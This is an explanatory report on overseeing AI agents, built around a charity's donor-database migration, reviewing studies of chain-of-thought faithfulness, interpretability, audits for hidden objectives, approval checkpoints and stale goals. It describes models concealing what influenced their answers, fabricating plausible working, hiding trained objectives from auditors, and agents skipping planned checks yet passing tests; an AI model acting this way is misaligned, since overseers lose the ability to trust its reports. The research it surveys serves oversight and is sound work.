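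But an agent can't easily tell a real objection from a fake one. Anyone who can edit the code can sign a comment as a security reviewer, and could use that comment to persuade an agent to ignore a good rule. It is usually safer for the agent to stop and ask. Saebo and colleagues sensibly counted refusals as neither compliance nor violation.

An agent doesn't need to ask about every change to a plan. If the charity's old database is too slow to export 12,000 records at once, the agent can reasonably export them in batches and note the change. But it should ask before skipping the trial import, because the staff may have reasons for that check that aren't in the plan.

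Making a limit stricter is usually less risky than relaxing it. If the agent finds "no mail please" in the notes field, it can hold back that donor's email, tell the staff it has done so, and let them decide.

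## Can anyone check that the written goal is the one the system pursues?

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still be working towards something other than the written goal. Suppose the charity's agent imports the 100 trial records and correctly leaves every marked donor off the mailing list. It may have applied the rule about marked donors, or it may have left out everyone who hasn't given for five years. If those were the same people in the trial, the list would be the same either way. The mistake would appear only in the full import, when a marked donor who gave £500 last week gets an email.

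The agent reads the charity's file, may write out a plan or some reasoning, and then computes its next action. The file and the reasoning are in English, but the computation is arithmetic on a huge quantity of numbers, and nobody can read it directly. Good behaviour so far doesn't establish that all three match. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. A system with a different goal may behave well whenever doing so serves that goal. Bad behaviour is ambiguous too, because an agent that keeps failing may have the right goal but lack the skill.

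### Does written reasoning name what changed the answer?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. To test whether the chain of thought accurately describes how the model reached its answer, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, and the chain of thought never mentions the hint, it has probably left out something that influenced the answer.

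In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often two models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young then tested 12 models and versions, including DeepSeek-R1 again. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then with each of six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times across the five kinds that added text to the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

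| What the hint claimed | Switched answers where the reasoning acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36 |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 54 |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 70 |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 78 |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79 |

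The overall rate was 70%, but it ranged from 40% for one model to 90% for another, and larger models were not reliably better. Models acknowledged cheating more often than they acknowledged going along with an expert or with their own earlier choice. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Failure to acknowledge the influence of earlier choices is a problem in long tasks, where agents often build on those choices. The charity's agent might keep leaving out the same donors because it did so yesterday, but give some other reason.

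People who read only the final answer see even less. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers. The hint appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and in none of its answers. The closing summary is therefore a poor way for the charity's staff to learn why the agent did something.

The exact rates are unreliable. A second method of judging the same reasoning gave an overall rate of 83%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, about twice its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. An unsure model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to report. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint may make a model reconsider its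 answer, and the reasons it then gives may be the ones that persuaded it.

Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. If an agent writes that it will skip the trial import to save time, the staff learn something important. But they can't conclude much from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. Studies from late 2026 find that leading models can do more of their thinking without writing it out, which makes the written reasoning a less complete record.

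### Finding a plan inside a network

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. Finding a plan there doesn't prove that the network follows it, because a network may hold information that it never uses. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the plan inside the network and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had learned by trial and error and had no built-in method of planning. The researchers trained *probes*, simple programs that predict something from a network's activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step there or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together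 the predictions formed routes, which became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

The researchers then made puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They altered activity in the agent's network to mark the short route as one it would never use and to point it towards the longer one. The agent then took the longer route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which part of the network they altered. After random changes of a similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of attempts. Getting the agent to push a box the long way round was harder, with success rates of 56% to 81%, against 4% to 32% for random changes.

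This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes found. But the researchers knew what a Sokoban plan would look like, and the network's activity was laid out like the board. It is not obvious what a plan for moving donor records would look like in a network's activity.

Language models sometimes plan ahead too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using an approximate copy made of *features*, units that often correspond to recognisable ideas. When the model had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it wrote the first word of the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

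The same method revealed cases where the model's account of its work was wrong. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the total and separately worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one. That mistake is harmless. In a more serious case, the researchers gave the model a calculation it couldn't do and suggested an answer. It wrote out what looked like a calculation, but inside the network it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a step that would lead there. If the charity's manager mentions that about 900 donors are marked, an agent could likewise produce a count near 900 with convincing working.

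These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can use the method to expose some false explanations, but not yet to certify that one is true.

### Reading a goal from internal activity

Arghal and colleagues looked for a goal as well as a plan. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a maze one step at a time to a goal square. Before the model reasoned about a move, probes could identify roughly 70% to 75% of the squares from its activity, and they usually placed the goal within two squares of its real position. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map the probes recovered. Many of its mistakes therefore seem to come from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal.

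After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to read. The best probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time, though guessing would almost never get all five right.

Some mazes contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. If so, a habit from training was competing with the goal in its instructions. The model still reached the goal in 99% of these attempts, so anyone who checked only the results would have missed this behavior.

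Unlike Bush and colleagues, they could not reliably steer the model by changing what they had found. Changes worked only when made in every layer of the network at once, and only at the points where the model read the map or was about to move. The probes may therefore have recovered information that the model holds but doesn't use in that form.

Other tools describe a model's internal activity in English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced the *activation oracle*, a language model that answers questions about another model's activity. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one model describes a piece of activity in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original.

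With such a tool, an auditor could look for why the charity's agent left a donor out without relying on the agent's own explanation. But the tool's answer might also be wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these autoencoders make false claims about the text a model was reading, and that more training doesn't make them less frequent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that an oracle can develop blind spots for the information it is supposed to reveal.

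### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers can test methods of checking a model's goal by deliberately giving a model a secret one. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They trained it on documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for catering to some of them. The model also catered to biases it had never been rewarded for, which suggests that it had learned the general goal. Training also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not disclose them.

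Lindsey and colleagues examined this model and found a feature that represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text appeared outside a chat. One of the biases was a supposed preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the feature and others like it cut the chance of the model adding such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers therefore traced a goal to part of the mechanism behind it, but they knew the goal before they started.

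An auditor normally has to work without that knowledge. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

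It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model. The most helpful tool raised this to 58%. That tool had a second AI write varied pieces of text for the model to continue outside the chat format, where the model was less likely to hide its behaviour. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped less. They raised success from 40% to 47% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22%.

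Some behaviours were much easier to find because they showed up in ordinary conversation. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

A stronger investigator would probably do better, since this one often failed to use the evidence its tools produced. But the test was also generous, because the investigator knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none. An audit that finds nothing should therefore reassure the charity only slightly.

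### Agents whose rules people can read

Another approach is to build an agent whose readable rules are also the mechanism that controls it. A *decision tree* is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pot is full, whose answers lead to an action. If an agent runs on the same decision tree it shows people, the rules they read can't differ from the rules it follows. Two experiments, both from before today's agents, tested whether this helps people work with such an agent.

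Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used the building game Minecraft in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. First, 48 people watched an agent at work and answered questions about it. Seeing its decision tree helped them understand its choices and predict its next ones. Then 30 other people each built a house while the agent collected materials. They worked with no explanation, a short message about what the agent was doing, or the full decision tree.

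The 13 slower players, whom the researchers called novices, built the house faster with the short message than with no explanation, but the full tree didn't help them. The 17 faster players, the experts, took longer when they had an explanation. The researchers suspect that reading it took more of the experts' attention than it saved. They grouped the players only after looking at their building times, so the difference between novices and experts needs confirming. Players still rated the agent as more intelligent when they could see its tree, although it was the same agent throughout.

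The players could read the tree but not change it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let some people read and change a tree. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, made soup with an agent in a cooking game. They played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the partners to pass each other ingredients, while in the other they could work together or separately.

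In the second kitchen, people who could edit the tree between rounds scored higher than people who could only read it, and they improved from round to round. In the first kitchen, editing gave no significant advantage. Reading the tree without editing it gave no measurable benefit in either kitchen over playing with the same agent without seeing its rules.

A fifth group worked with an opaque neural network. In the first kitchen, this group scored significantly higher than every group with a tree. In the second, it beat the groups that couldn't edit, but its lead over those that could was not significant. The network was already the better player in simulations before the experiment, scoring 403 in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, while the trees scored 315 and 171.

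Readable rules scored lower than the network with the training methods of the time, but that gap may be avoidable. The researchers also wrote a simple strategy by hand for the second kitchen, where two agents shared ingredients. It scored 408, which beat the network, so good readable rules existed that the training method hadn't found. People also had to be able to use the rules. Players who knew decision trees well improved more in the second kitchen, and opinions of the editing screen varied widely.

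A small decision tree couldn't do the charity's whole job, because it can't understand "no mail please" in a notes field. But the agent could write a ten-line program that produces the mailing list and leaves out marked donors. The database officer could read the program and know that the same code will run. The officer might still misjudge what it does, as people often did with formal rules, but wouldn't have to guess at the agent's motives.

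### What a shared document can guarantee

The charity's file alone can't guarantee that the agent is pursuing the written goal, but it gives people a fixed standard to compare the work with. They can then tell whether the agent broke a stated rule or nobody had stated the rule. A more detailed file would give them more to compare, but it still wouldn't show that the agent had adopted the goal.

For some rules, the comparison is enough. The charity can test whether marked donors are on the mailing list without knowing the agent's reasons. It should repeat the test for each mailing, because an agent that got the right result for the wrong reason may fail with different donors.

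Other goals are much harder to check from the results. Suppose the file asks the agent to choose newsletter stories that give a fair picture of the charity's work, and the agent instead favours stories that bring in donations. Each story would be true, and each choice would look reasonable. The staff might publish a year of newsletters before anyone noticed that none of them mentioned a failed project.

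## Do approval checkpoints make people examine the plan?

A written plan is a useful check on an agent only if people read it. At a checkpoint, the software can detect that someone has approved the plan, but not whether they have read it. If the charity's manager presses "Accept" after two seconds, the agent will still start work. People often approve plans they have only skimmed. Some checkpoint designs get them to look harder and ask for more useful changes, but these designs take more time. It is still unclear whether they help people catch more mistakes.

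### Where a checkpoint can stand

The charity could put a checkpoint at any of four points in its migration.

| Position | What staff would check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | The plan and its assumptions | Anything the agent later does differently |
| During the work | The 100 records in the trial import | Problems that appear only in the other 11,900 |
| Before an act that nobody can undo | The final mailing list | Damage from earlier steps, such as deleted records |
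| After the work | The new database and the emails sent | Little, but they can't take back an email |

Corrections take the least effort before work starts, but at that point the reviewer can see only what the agent intends to do. Checking the final mailing list lets the reviewer see what the agent did, though fixing a mistake at that stage may mean repeating days of work.

Companies that build these systems tend to favour the third position. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide to the company's project-tracking software, recommends requiring approval for actions that people can't cleanly undo, along with a review of the output before release. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that also focuses people's effort on a few consequential steps. Neither source shows that people examine the work carefully at these checkpoints.

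### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used agents at work. They found four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, worked on the plan with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result afterwards.

Developers rarely watched the agent live, according to the summary of the study in *Waypoint*. Some assumed that the agent would follow the plan, so they put less effort into reviewing its code. Others took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

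Treating the plan as a proxy is risky because agents often skip or reorder steps. The lack of live monitoring is less surprising, since people delegate work partly to stop paying attention to it. But it means showing the agent's progress is a poor substitute for a checkpoint that makes the agent stop.

The study can't show how common these habits are, because the researchers chose heavy users of agents, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder, which seems likely.

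### Approving without reading

In interviews for the Waypoint project, held before the system was built, six of 10 software practitioners described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or passing straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the change later or expected to inspect the result.

It can be reasonable to check either the plan or the result closely and skim the other. One person spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. Another barely looked at the finished code, having already seen the design in the plan. This becomes dangerous when two such people work together. The charity's manager might approve the plan with little scrutiny because the database officer will check the mailing list, while the officer only glances at the list because the manager has approved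 the plan.

One interviewee who had skipped a section said that reading it would have saved 30 minutes when they deployed the software. Another said that an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same habit on a larger scale, though in reviews of finished code rather than plans. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes that coding agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier part of their reviewing and 36.8% in the later part. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers weren't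 simply becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, though they accept that the agents' code may have improved. The drop in comments doesn't show which explanation is right, because better code also needs fewer comments, and reviewers have less to say about changes they approve. Someone would have to count the bugs the reviewers let through to find out whether they had become careless.

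### What an approval rate can show

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a system that Atlassian built for its own engineers. HULA picks the files to change for a task and writes a plan. An engineer can edit the plan or ask for a new one, and HULA writes the code once the engineer approves the plan. The researchers followed 663 real tasks.

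| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| An engineer gave HULA the task | 663 |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 |
| An engineer approved the plan | 433 |
| HULA produced code | 376 |
| An engineer submitted the code to colleagues for review | 95 |
| The team added the code to its software | 56 |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but this may not show strong support, because they had to approve a plan to see any code and approval committed them to nothing. Only 13% of the approved plans led to code that a team used. In a survey, 41% of participants agreed that the plans accurately matched the task. In a test on past Atlassian tasks without human help, HULA found on average only 30% of the files that engineers had changed.

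These figures don't show that the approved plans were bad, either. Engineers could correct the list of files before approving a plan, and a good plan can still lead to poor code. Engineers could also copy the code and finish it themselves.

An approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are careful. Suppose 18 of every 100 plans are wrong. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 18 approves 82%, but so does one who rejects 18 good plans and accepts all the wrong ones. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which plans were wrong. The charity could occasionally show its staff a deliberately faulty plan, such as one with no filter for marked donors, and count how often they notice the fault. It would have to ensure that the agent could never carry out that plan.

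### A plan designed for review

Waypoint is designed to direct a reviewer's attention to the parts of a plan that matter most. Each plan opens with what the work will and won't cover, and lists what the agent read and what it couldn't reach. It lists assumptions separately and marks each with its supporting evidence: a project file, an outside source, a test the agent will run later, or none. The plan highlights unusual decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected, and collapses details that only the agent needs. Every phase ends with acceptance criteria.

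In Waypoint, developers can comment on any part of the plan, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, or add criteria. The agent then revises the plan until they accept it. Waypoint's designers feared that making developers confirm each assumption would encourage rubber-stamping, so the system treats anything a developer doesn't reject as accepted. The accepted plan therefore doesn't show which assumptions somebody checked and which nobody read.

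The designers compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen: recovering deleted bookmarks and arranging bookmarks by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and an ordinary plan mode for the other.

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision, in minutes | 18.0 | 8.2 |
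| Rounds of revision that developers started | 21 | 21 |
| Requests, questions and comments | 83 | 54 |
| – about tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| – correcting or adding software behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| – about the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| – about how the agent should run the session | 2 | 8 |
| Feeling of control (1–5) | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |

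The times include the agent's own revisions. With Waypoint, developers asked for more changes to what the software would do and how the agent would check it, and spent less effort making the plan readable. Review was still patchy, and in seven of the 32 sessions the developer made no requests or comments.

Fifteen of the 16 developers said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their scores on a short quiz didn't differ significantly between the two systems. Only one of the three questions was about the plan, so the quiz could easily have missed a real improvement. Even so, greater willingness to approve a plan isn't clearly a benefit unless the plan is better or the reviewer understands it better. The researchers planted no mistakes, so the study doesn't show whether Waypoint helps people reject a bad plan.

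Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help. Every result passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, but so did 16 attempts in which the agent had no plan. So the agents didn't need a reviewed plan to produce the tested behaviour for these two features. But the tests missed other problems. One agent working from an ordinary plan passed them all even though it finished only the server software and left out the planned web and mobile screens.

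The researchers also traced 51 commitments that developers had added to the plans, such as showing how many days remained before the software permanently deleted a bookmark. Agents kept 31 of the 33 commitments in Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 in ordinary ones. Six of the seven they broke in ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. For example, the last step in one developer's plan was to compare the result against every requirement, but the agent never did this.

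Some of this advantage may come from what happened after approval. Waypoint's agents had special instructions to check the criteria and record evidence when implementing a plan. The commitments also differed between the two systems, and the designers judged for themselves whether the agents had kept them. Implementation took longer with Waypoint (21.7 minutes on average versus 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 versus $3.29).

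Some checking also remained after approval. Of the 210 acceptance criteria in the Waypoint plans, 49 needed a person's judgement, and nobody evaluated those in the study. A team that used Waypoint for real work would have to find time to evaluate such criteria.

### Questions that slow the reader down

A checkpoint can also require people to think before they continue. Researchers call such a design a *cognitive forcing function*. It might hide an AI's recommendation until the user has made their own decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested such designs on single decisions, before today's agents existed. Forcing functions reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

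Later results have been less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with the resulting drafts. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

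People who answered the question about assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who answered the "what if" question. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no question, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that either question helped.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. People who answered the assumptions question had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who got no question. But in the same analysis, people also did better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the reverse of the raw figures. The researchers may have swapped right and wrong answers by mistake, in which case the analysis would favour the assumptions question.

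Ghosh and colleagues have better evidence that questions change where people look. In separate sessions with 12 people, four began with the plan, five went to the draft first, and three used the plan mainly for reference. When they had to answer a question about the plan, people often inspected steps they had passed over and went back to the source material.

Another option is to ask people questions before the AI produces anything. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested this with 297 people who each wrote two business briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half had to answer questions before they got a draft. The questions covered who the reader was and what that reader should do, then how to structure the brief and what it should consider. Nobody had to answer them for the second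 brief.

| | With prompts first | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief, in minutes | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| Time on second brief, in minutes | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Mental load during first brief (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Remembered the first brief's topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Remembered the second brief's topic | 54% | 38% |

The prompts improved the first brief by 0.29 of the typical spread in scores and the second by 0.21. The second brief took no extra time, and people who had used the prompts earlier also gave the AI clearer instructions, so they seem to have learned something, at least for the rest of the session. Yet they rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control of it. Waypoint's users had the opposite experience, so extra work doesn't always make people feel less in control.

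The improvement was small, about 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and most of the scores came from an AI judge. Human raters saw a larger difference in a sample of 107 briefs, but only their versions had headings and other formatting. The memory results come from only about half the participants. More importantly, the participants were setting goals, not approving a plan. The experiment supports asking the charity's manager what the mailing is for before the agent starts, but it gives little evidence about whether the manager will read the plan that follows.

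### Who approves what in a team

When several people share a task, they also have to decide who will approve which steps. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) studied this in 1,482 simulated sessions with no real people. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, played the AI agent and its two human colleagues, a data specialist and a researcher. The teams analysed archaeological data and had to reach a conclusion that the evidence supported.

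The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 on its own. With one of the two simulated colleagues it scored 0.68 or 0.69, and with both it scored 0.63. Extra colleagues produced more messages and activity, but their useful observations often didn't reach the final answer.

Other teams first wrote a shared record of who knew what, who would do what, and what evidence the answer needed, then chose which actions would need approval and who would give it. This raised the score of three-person teams by 0.13, to about 0.76. Two-person teams gained only 0.03 and 0.05, too little to be sure of. Even the three-person teams' lead over the agent working alone was only about as large as the uncertainty in the agent's score.

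The result suggests that a checkpoint works better when it goes to someone with relevant knowledge. For the charity, that means sending the mailing list to the database officer, who knows about the notes field, rather than to whoever is free. But the simulation leaves out the main weakness of real checkpoints, which is that busy reviewers may approve a plan without reading it. A model playing a reviewer has no other work to do, so the finding can't show that real teams would read what they approve.

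### Where a checkpoint earns its cost

A checkpoint is most useful just before an action that nobody can undo, if the reviewer has something concrete to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The charity's final mailing list meets both conditions, because nobody can recall the emails and the officer can compare a sample of names with the old records in a few minutes.

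Reviewing the plan is worth the time when a wrong start would be hard to correct or the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. Ten extra minutes is reasonable before moving 12,000 records but too long for correcting one donor's address. Developers already make this distinction. Fourteen of Waypoint's 16 users said the tool made them more confident about large or risky changes, and one said they would go back to the faster plan mode for a small bug fix.

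Frequent checkpoints are harder to justify. If the charity's agent asked for approval after every 100 records, staff would have to approve 120 batches, and few people would read the 80th as closely as the first. It would be better for software to check every batch for missing fields and marked donors, and to call a person only when a check fails or requires judgement. Kotalwar and colleagues cite an experiment on an automated research system in which targeted intervention worked better than requiring approval at every step, though the experiment didn't use real people either.

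The charity could also replace the "Accept" button with a question that the officer can't answer without reading donor records. Before showing the agent's mailing list, the software could show the officer 20 records, including some with entries in the notes field, and ask which donors should get the email. It would then compare the officer's answers with the agent's list. Nobody has tested this on an agent's work, and the officer may well find it annoying. But a donor with "no mail please" in the notes would show up as a disagreement while there was still time to fix the list.

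## How can shared goals and plans be kept current and open to challenge?

A reviewer can check an agent's work carefully and still approve a mistake if the written goal is out of date. Suppose the charity's written goal says to send the spring mailing to everyone who has given in the past five years. The trustees then decide to write only to people who gave last year, but nobody updates the written goal. The agent builds the five-year list, and the database officer confirms that it matches the goal. The goal was right when the manager wrote it, and it still looks just as authoritative. Specifications in software projects go out of date in the same way.

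### Three teams that lost track

Lindley and colleagues studied three teams in 2026, and in each team people's understanding of the work diverged from the written record in a different way.

The scientific team, whose members gave three different answers to one question from their agent, discussed such questions around one person's screen and reached a common view. But much of that discussion never reached the specification or the agent, so a colleague who took over later could see what the agent had produced but often couldn't tell why.

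The machine-learning team relied on quarterly objectives, two-week sprint plans and weekly meetings. Between meetings, members believed they were pursuing the same objective but differed slightly on priorities, what counted as success or what came next. They often discovered this only at the next meeting. The reasons for a decision mostly stayed in the memories of the people who were there when it was made.

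The third team was the researchers themselves. Their agents looked first at goal files, which were often out of date. Some of the team's newer thinking had come from conversations with agents, and the records of those conversations were never added to the wider repository.

Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle that fits all three cases:

- **Build.** People and agents establish enough common understanding to act. The charity's staff agree who should get the mailing.
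- **Act.** Someone relies on that understanding. The agent starts on the list.
- **Drift.** Interpretations come apart. The trustees change the audience, and only the manager hears about it.
- **Rebuild.** The people involved renew their understanding before the next step.

The stages can overlap, and drift isn't always harmful. Two people can hold different views of a goal for months if their next actions don't conflict. Rebuilding matters most at what Lindley and colleagues call *consequential moments*, such as sending the mailing, when someone is about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo.

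People need to know the record's status to recognise such a moment. Lindley and colleagues suggest four kinds of status, which the charity could use as follows.

| Status | What people need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current or historical | Can anyone act on this now? | The plan for the trial import is historical once the import is over |
| Upheld or superseded | Did it survive later work? | The trustees' decision supersedes the five-year rule |
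| Accepted or opposed | Who agrees with it? | The manager accepts the new rule, but the officer thinks it leaves out loyal donors |
| Fit for its role or in need of revision | Can this person or agent still do the job? | An agent set up for the old database needs new instructions |

A status can differ between people as well as over time, and a single "approved" label would hide any disagreement. For example, the manager may consider the trial import checked because someone looked at it, while the officer considers it unchecked because nobody opened the notes field.

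Lindley and colleagues make eight proposals for software. Three would help people understand whether a record still holds, who can verify what, and where people are uncertain or disagree. Three more are about upkeep: capturing reasons, making clarification part of the work, and maintaining the team's conventions for using its records. The last two would show people only the status information they need and prompt them to rebuild before a consequential action.

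The framework is untested. The three cases helped produce it, so they can't confirm it. They also come from small studies in which AI assisted with the analysis. The warning about stale goals is more convincing than the remedies, because the researchers saw goals go stale in their own files.

### Noticing that a goal has changed

People often change their minds without telling their partner. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a kitchen robot that tries to detect this. The robot knows 30 recipes and many possible sequences of steps for each. As the person cooks, it keeps several theories about which of their past actions still matter. If none of these fits any recipe, it infers that the person has switched. It then discards past actions, starting with those that the fewest recipes use, until the rest fit a recipe again. Meanwhile it does jobs that would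 help with many of the remaining recipes, leaving the person to take the steps that reveal more about which recipe they are making.

In one demonstration, a researcher started a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot inferred that the new goal was a fruit parfait and fetched oatmeal. An earlier method, which relied on recent actions, didn't recognize the change until the final step. The new method also did better in simulations covering 870 pairs of first and second recipes.

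But those simulations used programs in place of people, and the only human partner was one of the researchers. The robot also needs a complete list of possible goals, which the charity doesn't have. It can detect a change of mind only from what people do, so the agent would have nothing to observe when the trustees made a decision at a meeting.

Language models have trouble keeping information current even when they receive evidence that it has changed. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user cycles to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked each model three kinds of question. In this scenario, they asked directly whether the user still cycled, asked for a bike maintenance plan as if the user did, and asked simply for a commuting plan for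 the week.

The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55% of the time overall. The table shows its scores as percentages.

| Kind of question | The new remark concerned the same fact | The new remark had a knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about the old fact | 92 | 69 |
| Assumed the old fact was still true | 30 | 14 |
| Made a practical request | 71 | 55 |

The second row is the worrying case for teams. If the manager missed the trustees' meeting and asks for "the list of five-year donors", an agent that has read the minutes may still produce the list.

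Newer models may do better, and some of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away. A sensible assistant might ask whether the user has moved. Asking is probably also best when an agent infers that a goal has changed. The charity's agent could point out that the minutes and the page disagree, and let the manager decide which to follow.

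### Carrying a change through

Once someone notices a change, other entries may need to change too. If the mailing moves forward by two weeks, the trial import, the officer's review and the booking with the mailing house must also move forward.

Storing new information is not enough to keep shared goals and plans current. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that keeps notes from past conversations for a model to look up. When a question assumed an outdated fact, LightMem usually retrieved the newer information, but even when it did, the model's answer was wrong 99% of the time.

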